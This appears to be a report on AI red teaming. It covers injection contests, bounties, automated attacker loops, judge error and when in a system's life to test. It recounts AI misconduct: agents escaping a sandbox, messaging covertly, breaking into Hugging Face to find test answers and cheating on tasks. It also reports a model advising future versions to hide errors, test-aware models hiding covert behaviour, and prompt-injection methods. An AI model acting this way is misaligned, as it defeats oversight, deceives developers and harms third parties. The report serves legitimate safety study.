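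Competitions produce many attempts for little money. In both contests the prizes came to about $86 per entrant, though this leaves out the cost of building the scenarios and running the models. The number of successful attacks in the later contest rose steadily until the end, so entrants would probably have found more if it had run longer.

Entrants choose their own targets, so the attempts are spread unevenly. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. A contest with 464 entrants could therefore go differently if a handful of experts stayed away. The entrants also had information that a real attacker would probably lack, such as the full conversation before the attack and the exact action to aim for.

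The organisers and sponsors decide what counts as a success. OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the later scenarios and also had models in the contest. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper. The companies' role makes the scenarios more realistic but the ranking less independent, although the involvement of the UK and US government institutes is a partial check.

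The organisers decide what happens to entrants' attacks. They gave each company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the two government institutes all the attacks. They published 95 attacks on the open-weight model Qwen, all of which had failed against every closed model. NIST, which houses the US institute, values such competitions for showing how well systems withstand people who are actively inventing attacks. Gray Swan plans to repeat them every quarter.

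Companies can also run a contest around a single product design. In the *LLMail-Inject* contest, entrants planted instructions in emails to try to make a simulated assistant take unauthorised actions. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), whose authors came from Microsoft and seven other organisations, released the attacks as a public dataset. The dataset helps other developers test their defences, though attackers can also read it.

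### Bug bounties

A bug bounty usually stays open, unlike a competition, which ends on a set date. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* reports that Microsoft paid 562 researchers over $20 million in the year to June 2026, across all its products, not just AI. The average was roughly $7,900 per eligible report, and the largest reward was $200,000.

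The rules of a bounty or competition determine which flaws people look for. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty covers prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's data or take a harmful action, but only if the attack works at least half the time. The threshold spares staff from checking flukes, but it also excludes attacks that could do real damage. If an injected email works one time in ten, and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends twenty has an 88 per cent chance of at least one success. The same attack would count as a success in either of Gray Swan's competitions.

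Bounty hunters aren't paid for showing that a defence works, so they have little reason to report failed attempts. A bounty therefore can't produce an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many attempts failed. A month without reports could mean that a product is secure or that researchers found a better-paid target.

### Outside testers' rights and developers' objections

In October 2024, researchers from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and the non-profit Humane Intelligence held a workshop on outside evaluation of AI. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) summarises the workshop. Rumman Chowdhury, who led Humane Intelligence, objected that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". She argued this can bias results and make them hard to compare or apply to other settings. Outsiders can examine a problem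 in more depth and from more points of view.

Many speakers agreed that outsiders who test AI systems in good faith need a safe harbour, a promise of legal and technical protection. Legal protection would stop a company from suing them. Technical protection would stop it from closing their accounts for sending harmful prompts, which testing requires but the company's usage rules may forbid. Without such promises, a researcher who finds a jailbreak may choose not to report it. Software security already has legal protections and established ways to report flaws, and the speakers wanted something similar for AI, with standard procedures and shared terms.

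The competition results strengthen the case for shared reporting. Many of the attacks that Zou and colleagues collected worked on models from several companies. If a researcher reports such an attack to only one developer, the others remain exposed. A shared reporting channel could alert all of them, but it would also give more people access to a working attack.

Developers have reasons to limit outside testing. Ahmad and colleagues list several:

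- Outside campaigns take a lot of staff time and money, which smaller organisations may not have.
- A published jailbreak can help criminals before the developer has a defence.
- Early access can give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business.
- Reading harmful material for days can cause testers psychological harm.

Outside testing can also create a security risk. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that a badly configured environment in an outside evaluation had let its models reach the public internet, and said it would review its approach to such tests.

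Most of these concerns apply to invited tests of unreleased models. They are weaker objections to a safe harbour for people who test a product already on sale, because those people receive no secret versions and require little from the developer until they report something. The danger of publishing working attacks remains. Microsoft encourages researchers in its Zero Day Quest, a bounty contest that includes AI products, to publish flaws after it has repaired them, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft offers $5 million for cloud and AI vulnerabilities*. That works for ordinary software bugs, but many weaknesses of AI models have no known repair, so waiting for one could keep a finding secret indefinitely. A fixed deadline would avoid this, but researchers would sometimes publish an attack that still works.

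## Manual, automated and mixed testing

Testers of every kind can type each attack by hand or have programs do most of the work. This section describes five degrees of automation.

| Degree | What programs do | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Nothing except run the target | Goals, wording, when to give up and what counts as a success |
| People with tools | Translate, reword or send prompts in bulk; sort the answers | Which ideas to try and which answers matter |
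| Replay of a fixed set | Send every stored attack and score the answers | Which attacks belong in the set and when to replace them |
| Search by an attacker model | Write attacks, try them and improve them | The goal, the rules, the budget and the scoring |
| Agent-run engagement | Choose the methods, run them and draft the report | The purpose and limits of the test, and what to do about the findings |

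Tools spare testers repetitive work. Microsoft's PyRIT, for example, can translate or encode a prompt, carry on a conversation over several turns and score the answers. Testers still have to choose its components and know how to combine them. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) complain in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* that this takes time away from testing. They work for Dreadnode, whose product competes with PyRIT.

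A replay sends the same attacks to every target, which makes it easy to compare two versions of a model. A search writes new attacks in response to what the target does. Programs that calculate attack strings from a model's gradients also count as search, even if no language model writes them.

An engagement can mix these degrees of automation. A tester might find a promising trick by hand, have a program try hundreds of variations, and add the ones that work to a stored set. If a report only calls a test "automated", the test could have used a replay, a search or an agent.

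### The attack loop

Suppose a program attacks the email assistant from the earlier example. A person sets the goal of making the assistant forward a confidential message to a stranger. An attacker model writes an email with a hidden instruction, and the assistant reads it during its ordinary work. A judge scores what the assistant did. The attacker model receives the score, and often the assistant's answer, and revises the email. This repeats until an attack works or the budget runs out.

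*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop as four steps: propose attacks, score them, select the best and update the method. The description also fits human testers.

In one of their programs, a language model reads a selection of past attempts with their scores and writes eight new ones. A second model rates each attempt from 1 to 10. The ratings show which failed attempts came closest to succeeding.

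Another of their programs uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The attacker model gets five tries per session, and after many sessions the training adjusts its weights to favor the attempts that scored well. This improves the attacker model itself, whereas the first program collects better attacks without changing its model.

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's much larger version of this training. In each round, the software picks a task for a defending model, a place where the attacker may insert text, and a goal for the attack, such as leaking a private key. The attacker, GPT-Red, tests drafts on the defender and then submits one attack. It earns a reward if the attack works, while the defender earns one for resisting and finishing its original task. Both models learn from the result, so GPT-Red has to keep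 finding new attacks as the defenders improve.

An attacker's success depends on the chance to revise its attempts as well as on the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues gave an attacker model the same number of queries either as independent attempts or as a sequence in which it could learn from each result. The attacker succeeded more often with the sequence, and this advantage grew with the number of queries.

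People still have to set limits, because a program rewarded for success may exploit anything they forgot to forbid. For example, GPT-Red is allowed to change one search result or a few unimportant files, but not the search tool, which a real attacker could not reach. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, and GPT-Red gets no reward for them.

### What a stored set misses

Nasr and colleagues used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks for AI agents, to compare a stored attack with their search program. The stored attack was a single template that comes with AgentDojo. The search program could query the target up to 800 times in each scenario.

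| Target | Stored attack | Search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter for injected instructions | 0% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, retrained to resist injections (MetaSecAlign) | 5% | 96% |

A team that only replayed the template would have concluded that GPT-5 Mini was safe from prompt injection. The search succeeded more often partly because it had hundreds of tries per scenario and the template did not. But when it succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, it typically took only about 58 queries, which a real attacker could easily make.

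Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences using search, reinforcement learning, gradients and human testers. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences. Some of the developers had trained their models on known attacks, and a model can learn to recognise those without becoming any harder to attack in other ways.

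A good result against a search program does not prove that a model is safe either. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to use the attacks from their study as a training target, because a defence that stops one program may fail against another. OpenAI has used GPT-Red and its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2, so tests with GPT-Red alone are weaker evidence of those models' safety than tests with an attacker that was not used in their training.

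### When the judge is wrong

Automated testing produces far more answers than people can read, so teams usually use a program, called a judge, to identify which attacks succeeded. Suppose a team makes 10,000 attempts and 100 succeed. If the judge correctly flags 90 per cent of the successes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the failures, it will flag 585 attempts, of which only 90 succeeded.

| | Judge reports success | Judge reports failure | Total |
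|---|---|---|---|
| Real successes | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Real failures | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

The judge labels 585 attempts as successes, but only 90 of them, or about 15 per cent, are real. The reported success rate is 5.85 per cent, almost six times the true rate of 1 per cent. The judge labels 95 per cent of all attempts correctly, yet most of the successes it reports are false because failures far outnumber real successes.

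The same judge's reported successes would be much more reliable with a weaker target. If 5,000 of the 10,000 attempts succeeded, it would label 4,750 as successes, and 4,500 of those labels would be correct.

People can check the 585 reported successes by hand. At two minutes each, that takes about 20 hours, compared with more than 330 hours for all 10,000. This check removes the false alarms but does not recover the ten successes that the judge missed. Those ten are among the 9,415 reported failures, and a random sample of 300 of those failures would have about a 27 per cent chance of including at least one.

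A team that knows its judge's error rates can also rearrange the earlier formula for the reported rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) / (recognition rate − false alarm rate).

Here that gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or 1 per cent. But when successes are rare, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the false alarm rate. If the team assumed a false alarm rate of 5.5 per cent instead of 5, it would estimate a true rate of about 0.4 per cent.

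A second judge with the same error rates would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 25 if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. It would also reject nine of the 90 real successes. But two language models may well make the same mistakes, in which case the second would remove fewer false alarms.

The attack loop makes judge errors more common, because the attacker model searches for high scores whether or not they are correct. Nasr and colleagues saw this when they attacked StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. They scored each attack by how likely the target was to produce a chosen phrase. The attacker model learned to repeat the phrase many times, which raised the score because language models tend to continue repeated patterns. The higher score revealed little about whether StruQ worked, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

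A script that checks an agent's actions can be wrong too. In the human part of Nasr and colleagues' study, the automatic check sometimes failed, and people had to decide appeals.

### Whether people or programs attack better

Four comparisons of testing methods published since 2024 had different results. In the oldest, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024), experienced testers tried to get 240 kinds of harmful answer from models with added defences. Up to three testers could try each item, for up to 30 minutes each. Against three of the defences, the human success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than that of six automated methods combined.

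The testers could hold a conversation, while the automated methods had to succeed with a single message. This probably explains much of the gap, since about 92 per cent of the testers' successes took more than one message. Two of the automated methods had a different advantage because they used the models' internals. Li and colleagues warn against treating the result as a one-to-one comparison, and add that human testing cost orders of magnitude more.

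The defence Cygnet resisted automated attacks better than representation rerouting did, but human testers broke Cygnet more often than they broke representation rerouting. Automated tests may therefore rank two defences in the wrong order for a developer who is mainly worried about human attackers.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite result in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*. They work for Dreadnode, which runs a website where visitors attack language models to solve security puzzles. Their data covers 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 puzzles. Counting each person's work on each puzzle as one case, they found that people who used automation solved 69.5 per cent of their cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for those who worked only by hand.

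The visitors chose their own methods, so the two groups probably also differed in skill and persistence. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with 8 for manual sessions. This difference alone could explain the gap, as in the earlier comparison of two jailbreaks.

Mulla and colleagues also had to guess who had used automation. They first labelled sessions of ten or fewer requests as manual and those of more than 1,000 as automated, then used a classifier and two language models for the unclear ones. Someone who typed three prompts out of curiosity and left would normally count as a manual failure, which lowers the manual success rate. The automated success rate is also biased downwards, because people tend to automate only when a puzzle is too hard to solve quickly by hand.

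Of the "automated" cases, 187 combined manual and automated sessions and 160 were purely automated. The mixed cases succeeded 63.1 per cent of the time and the purely automated ones 76.9 per cent. Mulla and colleagues nevertheless recommend mixing the two, with people coming up with ideas and programs trying variations. The lower success rate of the mixed cases is only weak evidence against this advice, because people who switch methods partway through have probably got stuck.

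Manual solutions were faster, with a median time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones. The paper reports a 5.2-fold difference, though these medians differ by a factor of nearly eight. One visitor extracted a secret by hand on the twelfth try, while a program attacking a different puzzle succeeded only on its 614th, after more attempts than most people would make.

Nasr and colleagues made a closer comparison by giving the same 29 AgentDojo scenarios to their search program and to entrants in a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each scenario had at least one successful entrant, while the program succeeded in 69 per cent. Three entrants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75 per cent, but the program did better than the other two.

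The 100 per cent result is for the whole crowd, which could include several hundred people in a scenario, while the search was run only once. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have improved the search's results considerably. The search seems to have performed about as well as a strong individual and worse than a crowd.

By July 2026, Wallace and colleagues had reported that a program, GPT-Red, outperformed human attackers on scenarios from the later Gray Swan contest. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans when it could write only one attack, and did better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than either GPT-5.5 or the humans. The scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so it had not simply memorised them.

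This result comes from OpenAI's evaluation of its own system, and the budgets were very unequal. The contest's entrants competed for $40,000 in prizes, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-Red with about as much computing power as some of its largest reinforcement learning runs. But a developer can reuse the attacker once it is trained, while each new contest needs new prizes.

| Comparison | Task | People | Programs | Who did better |
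|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Get harmful answers from chat models | Experienced testers with 30 minutes per try and several messages | Six published methods with one message | People |
| Mulla and colleagues | Solve security puzzles | Website visitors, averaging 8 attempts a session | Visitors' own programs, averaging 472.5 attempts a session | Programs |
| Nasr and colleagues | Inject instructions into simulated agents | A crowd of contest entrants | One search run of up to 800 queries | The crowd |
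| Wallace and colleagues | Inject instructions into agents | Contest entrants | An attacker with very large-scale training | Programs |

The results differ partly because the groups of people differed so much. An average over website visitors includes many beginners, while a crowd's combined result reflects its best members. The share of human submissions that succeed can also be a poor measure of a defence. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, 9.3 per cent of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded without a filter called PromptGuard, and 23.8 per cent succeeded with it. The gap probably reflects differences in the participants' skill or experience, rather than the filter making the model easier to attack.

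Automated attackers have also improved with the models that run them. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 AI agents with human teams in a hacking contest, a task related to red teaming. An advanced agent outperformed most of the human teams in about a fifth of the time. Across four agent designs, the average success rate was 48.5 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.7 per cent with the older and smaller Haiku 3.5. Results from 2024 are therefore a poor guide to what automated attackers can do now.

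The evidence no longer supports a general claim that people are better than programs at prompt injection. But in all four comparisons, people chose the goals and defined success before the attacks began, so none tested whether a program can notice a kind of harm that nobody asked it to look for.

### What the instructions change

The choice of goal affects the results even when a program does all the attacking. For their 2026 paper, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisations had written for human red teamers and adapted each to three areas of harm (physical harm, psychological harm and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broadest version named only the area, the middle one named loss of life, and the most detailed one added a particular poison.

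This gave 45 versions of the instructions. One attacker model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 attacks for each version and refined them with the same search method. Feffer and colleagues ran the attacks against five open-weight models. Of the 22,500 total attacks, 20,812 gave usable results. A single model judged every answer. Because the attacker and search method stayed the same, the experiment could isolate the effect of the instructions.

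| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm | Low 18.3%; medium 16.1%; high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%; medium 14.9%; long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%; without 14.4% |
| Definitions of harm | With 15.1%; without 18.7% |

For physical harm and autonomy, attacks succeeded less often as the instructions became more specific, but for psychological harm the most specific instructions worked best. Naming a severe harm seems to have triggered refusals in some models. Against GLM-5.2, for example, attacks involving physical harm succeeded 13.9 per cent of the time with the broadest instructions and about 5 per cent with either of the more specific sets.

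Feffer and colleagues suggest that short instructions let the attacker use its existing knowledge, while long ones give it useful context. Medium-length instructions may restrict it without helping enough to compensate. Examples give it a pattern to copy, whereas definitions may make it more cautious or cause it to refuse.

The evidence is stronger for the area of harm and the level of detail, which Feffer and colleagues varied on purpose, than for length, examples and definitions, which they only recorded as they occurred in each version. Within each original set, either every version included examples or none did, so the effect of examples rests on a comparison of just five sets, which also differed in other ways. Scoring error could also explain part of the difference if some instructions led to attacks that were more likely to fool the judge.

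For comparison, the analysis found that a typical change of target model multiplied the odds of success by about 1.31, and a typical change in the area of harm by about 1.24. These changes would raise a success rate of 17 per cent to about 21 per cent and 20 per cent respectively. An organisation that compares two models but tests them with different instructions could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for a difference in safety.

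Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with an unnamed frontier model. Its attacks succeeded more often and it resisted attacks better, but the main patterns remained. The experiment did not include human red teamers, who may respond to the same instructions differently.

### Agents that run the engagement

A search program needs a person or an agent to choose the attack method and connect it to a target and a judge. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) traces how automated red teaming moved from single prompts to agents that plan, remember earlier steps and use tools. It argues that tests need several turns because a harmful goal may not appear in full in any single message.

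Dheekonda and colleagues describe a Dreadnode agent that an operator instructs in ordinary language, saying what to test and how aggressively. The agent then picks from more than 45 attack methods, 450 ways of altering a prompt and 130 ways of scoring the result. It runs the attacks, ranks the findings by severity and matches them to published security frameworks. During the test, the operator can ask for another method or more work on attacks that nearly succeeded.

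Dheekonda and colleagues report that the agent achieved an attack success rate of about 85 per cent against Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, without any human-written code. They also claim that it cuts weeks of work to hours. Dreadnode has a commercial interest in both results. The success rate against one open-weight model does not show how well the agent would perform against a better-defended product, or whether a human team would have found more serious flaws. The time saving is easier to believe, since an agent can plausibly write the connecting code much faster than a person.

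If the agent picks a poor scoring method, the error carries into the success rate, the severity ranking and the final report. A person who reads only the report would see consistent numbers and have little reason to doubt them. Someone should therefore read a sample of the original exchanges, including some that the agent scored as failures.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) automates the invention of test scenarios for agents that work on a user's computer. One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, devises the scenarios, builds them and probes the targets. The researchers then turned some of these cases into a fixed benchmark and ran it on seven agent programs, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with four leading models. A fixed benchmark makes comparisons between agents fairer, but it will go out of date as developers train against it. Using one model for every step may also limit the variety of scenarios.

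A human operator still has to decide which systems an agent may attack and be able to stop the test. These controls matter more as agents become better at attacking. An agent that can choose its own methods might attack a live service by mistake, or use a real customer's data.

### Supporting human testers

Developers automate red teaming mainly because programs are cheaper and faster than human testers, can cover more systems, and spare people from reading disturbing material. Zhang, Suh and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming*, accept these benefits but argue that automation should make human testers better at their work instead of replacing them. They compare red teaming with content moderation (removing harmful posts from online platforms), which went through a similar shift to automation.

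Platforms automated moderation partly to save money and process more posts. According to Zhang and colleagues, the pressure to work faster contributed to harsher conditions and high staff turnover, and it remains unclear whether automation made moderation more effective. Automated filters also flagged harmless posts, which moderators then had to review. An inaccurate judge could create the same extra work for red teamers. In the example above, reviewers would have to read 495 false alarms to confirm 90 real successes.

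Zhang and colleagues want tools that build testers' skills. Training software could introduce new testers to disturbing material gradually, starting with the mildest. A program could also generate variations of an expert's attack, leaving the expert more time for new ideas. They also want testers to keep control of decisions that need judgement, such as whether an ambiguous answer is harmful in a particular community. Moderation systems have made bad mistakes of this kind, such as removing pictures of breastfeeding and missing hate speech on Facebook during the crisis in Myanmar.

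Testers can be protected without being removed from the work. Zhang and colleagues suggest turning realistic images into drawings, which may be less upsetting but still clear enough to judge. Even with full automation, anyone who checks the results may still see upsetting material. Feffer and colleagues had to read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed answers from their automated experiment.

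The comparison with moderation is limited because moderators review a constant stream of other people's posts, while red teamers create their own material and can often choose what to work on. Zhang and colleagues base their argument on their earlier research on moderators and did not test these tools on red teamers. Their concern about skills is still plausible, because a tester who only approves an agent's reports gets little practice at attacking models and may become worse at noticing what the agent missed.

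## When in a system's life it is tested

A red team can start before any software exists, by questioning the plan for a system, and can still find problems after the company has switched the system off. The stage determines what the testers can access and how much the company can change in response.

Majumdar and colleagues divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and distinguish model red teaming from system red teaming. Model red teaming looks for the limits and unexpected behaviour of the model itself, so it can begin only once a partly trained model exists. System red teaming also covers what surrounds the model, including the company's plans, data and procedures, and runs through all seven stages.

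### From the first plan to retirement

The second column of this table follows Majumdar and colleagues, and the last two are largely inferences from what exists at each stage.

| Stage | What there is to attack | What a finding can still change | What testers cannot see yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | The idea and the reasons for it | Whether to build the system at all | How any model will behave |
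| Design | Plans for the components, permissions and monitoring | The architecture, at little cost | Whether the parts work as planned |
| Data | Datasets, and the routes by which someone could alter them | What goes into training | What the model will learn from it |
| Development | Checkpoints, code, outside software libraries and the training process | Data, rewards and further training | How the finished product will behave |
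| Deployment | The finished product and the servers it runs on | Safeguards, settings and the release date | Rare failures and unexpected uses |
| Maintenance | The live product, its updates and the staff who monitor it | Filters, updates and emergency procedures | Future attacks and changes in use |
| Retirement | Stored data, backups and software that still depends on the system | What to delete, and how to build the successor | Problems that appear after users have moved |

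For the email assistant in the first example, a red team at inception would ask whether the company needs AI for this job, whom it might harm and how an attacker could use it. Majumdar and colleagues want the company to write down what the system must never do, as well as what it should do. A tester might point out that an assistant that can send mail without the user's approval can also leak mail. At the design stage, the company could respond by limiting the assistant to drafting replies, which the user would have to send. In the original example, the company found the problem just before release and added a classifier, which some hidden instructions may still get past.

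At the data stage, testers check where the training material came from and who could have tampered with it. They may find that an outsider can add documents to one of the sources, but they can't observe the effect because there is no model yet. During development, they can attack checkpoints and the developer's own tools. A compromised software library could expose users' mail even if the model behaves well.

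Once the product is live, people use it in ways the developers did not expect, and heavy traffic can cause failures that never appeared under light test traffic. Testers can rehearse a failed update to see whether the company can restore the previous version. During maintenance, they can check whether staff notice a slow decline in the assistant's performance, or whether constant false alarms have led them to ignore real ones. After the assistant is retired, users' emails may survive in backups. The staff who could recognise its failures may have left, so the team that runs its successor will have to learn to recognise them again.

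Majumdar and colleagues propose this framework but do not measure whether early red teaming finds more flaws or saves money. It is also far from common practice, judging by Ren and colleagues' interviews in China.

System red teaming can catch failures that a test of the model alone would miss, but its results are harder to interpret. Stanford researcher Anka Reuel told NPR that each step from a model to a system to several interacting agents adds sources of variation to the result.

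### Training checkpoints and internal deployment

The seven stages do not separate training from the rest of development, and they do not include internal deployment. Both omissions matter for the most advanced models.

During training, testers can query each checkpoint as the developer saves it. If they find a flaw, the developer can still correct the data or rewards that caused it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from the user. Testers at this stage do not know how the remaining training will change the model, and they usually cannot test the final product's safeguards.

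In internal deployment, employees give the model real work, sometimes with access to the company's code and computers. Testers can see what it does with that access, and the company can withdraw the model without affecting any customers. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* describes how OpenAI withdrew an unreleased model in July 2026 after it ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Another risk is harder to notice. Developers increasingly use models to write the code for the next ones, and a model could distort that research by altering a few figures. Employees' use also reveals little about what millions of people outside the company will ask.

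### Why testing the final checkpoint may be too late

Outside testers usually receive a model shortly before its release. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that some evaluators now object to this timing because it misses behaviour that appears during training or internal use. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". Apollo Research expects the most advanced systems to exist first, and perhaps only, inside the companies that build them. A rule that requires testing before release will not cover a model that a company never plans to sell.

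Other risks come from how a developer runs the training, and the finished model may show no trace of them. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives the example of a developer that notices alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and trains the model on examples with more acceptable reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many rounds it becomes hard to distinguish from training the model to keep its reasoning looking innocent. Someone who tests only the final checkpoint will see innocent-looking reasoning but won't know how many rounds of training produced it.

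A model may also behave well because it recognises the test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate of this "evaluation awareness" was 1 to 2 per cent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6 per cent in later experimental models. When researchers suppressed the awareness, covert harmful behaviour became more common, which suggests that ordinary tests understate how often it occurs. In May 2026, Apollo Research (*Scheming research*) found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had yet observed in any model, in Meta's Muse Spark.

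Apollo argues for testing earlier to catch scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. It argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it avoids visible misbehaviour for as long as the developer has effective control, and its reasoning is too obscure for testers to work out what it would do in other circumstances. A half-trained model may not yet meet both conditions. However, an early checkpoint can also recognise a test, so testing earlier is not an obvious solution.

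Suppose a checkpoint from the middle of training mentions hiding its goals in 3 per cent of test tasks, and the final checkpoint never does. Later training may have removed the goals or taught the model not to mention them. A tester would need both checkpoints to notice the change and look for the point at which it happened. Apollo suggests choosing two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and inspecting the training data used between them. It also wants developers to record each intervention during training and what prompted it.

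Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, though it thinks it probably is. It acknowledges that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments, so there is no established way to test for one. Apollo also has an interest in developers adopting these assessments, because it intends to carry them out itself. Its practical argument is easier to accept. Testers can work on checkpoints while training continues, whereas every day spent testing the final version may delay the release. OpenAI's pilot for embedded evaluators includes access to checkpoints.

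### Do results from early checkpoints carry over?

A checkpoint tested during development can differ from the released product, because the developer may later change the training tasks, add refusal training and put classifiers around the model. Testers could work for a month on a flaw that the next round of training removes, or clear a checkpoint before later changes introduce a worse flaw. Charnock and colleagues noted that a model can change a lot even in the last 20 business days before release.

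Anthropic did not at first investigate an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 that had attacked real computers during a test as deeply as it investigated similar cases. It had found this case later than the others, and it also explained that the checkpoint was an early version of an older model, trained on a considerably different mix of tasks. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI developers, would let its members bring in outside assessors whenever is "most likely to produce meaningful test signals", so early tests are allowed but not required.

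Apollo accepts part of the objection. If a model starts to deceive users midway through training and later stops, Apollo considers this weaker evidence of scheming than a similar rise and fall in power-seeking. Apollo combined the two approaches in its April 2026 work for OpenAI on GPT-5.5 by comparing a "representative final checkpoint" with earlier ones.

How much the objection matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a company wants to know how its chatbot will behave with customers, results from an early checkpoint are a poor substitute for testing the chatbot. If it wants to know whether a checkpoint could do damage while staff are training or using it, later changes don't matter, because the damage would happen before them.

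### The Hugging Face incident

We can check these arguments against events at OpenAI in July 2026. During internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to contain them. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Stage of OpenAI's work |
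|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | One agent tries to get around its internet block and fails; others start leaving each other messages on a shared software service | Training |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet; at about this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden access | Training |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, but the staff on call advise that the test need not stop | Cybersecurity testing |
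| 5–7 July | OpenAI takes the damaged service offline, blocks the known routes and resumes testing | Cybersecurity testing |
| 8–13 July | Agents find another way out and break into Hugging Face | Cybersecurity testing |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity and connects it to the break-in | Response |

OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the activity, so a test scheduled for the week before release would never have taken place. Apollo Research concluded in September that testing final checkpoints could not have caught the incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The dates largely support this, since the first signs appeared in training runs two months before the break-in.

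If OpenAI had been preparing the same model for sale, a test before release would probably have shown that it was good at hacking, which the July tests were designed to measure. It might also have shown that the agents cheated when they got stuck. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Testers who read a sample of the failed attempts would have had a fair chance of noticing the cheating.

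A test of the finished product would probably have found much less. OpenAI later measured how readily its models attacked the computers around them during this kind of task. Using ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt could reduce the tendency by a factor of more than 100. If a model did this in 10 per cent of laboratory runs, the product might do it in fewer than one run in a thousand, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a good chance of seeing it once. A test that found no attacks could be correct about the product customers use without showing what the model would do in the laboratory.

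Testing a single agent would not have revealed the messages either, because they passed between agents working on separate tasks. Testing before release also could not have changed what OpenAI's staff did in May and June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The managers who dealt with the outage in early July did not understand why the messages mattered, although another team had seen some of them in May.

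The incident therefore only partly supports testing models earlier. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that had contributed to the research model, it found that unauthorised messages between agents had become more frequent as training went on. Regular tests of checkpoints could have revealed that trend. But OpenAI already had evidence of a problem in May and June, and more evidence would have helped only if someone had acted on it.

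System red teaming could test that weakness, for example by sending the on-call staff a realistic false report of an agent outside its sandbox and timing how long they take to stop the run. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who may stop a run. After the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A drill would show whether staff follow this rule at night.

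OpenAI also believes that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That monitoring did not cover the July tests. OpenAI improved its monitors using lessons from the incident, so the estimate may overstate how much warning they would give of an unfamiliar attack.

### Development, staging and production environments

The environment where a test runs is separate from the stage of the system's life. At most stages, testers can choose among the three environments in the Japanese guide: development, staging (a copy of the finished system) and production (the live system). For example, a company can test a model in its development environment years after releasing it, or let employees use an unreleased model through the live system.

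Developers often run their most dangerous tests in environments with fewer protections than production. OpenAI and Anthropic both switched off safeguards for their cybersecurity tests in 2026 to measure what the underlying models could do. This is a good reason, but without those safeguards, the isolation of the test environment is the main protection for everyone else.

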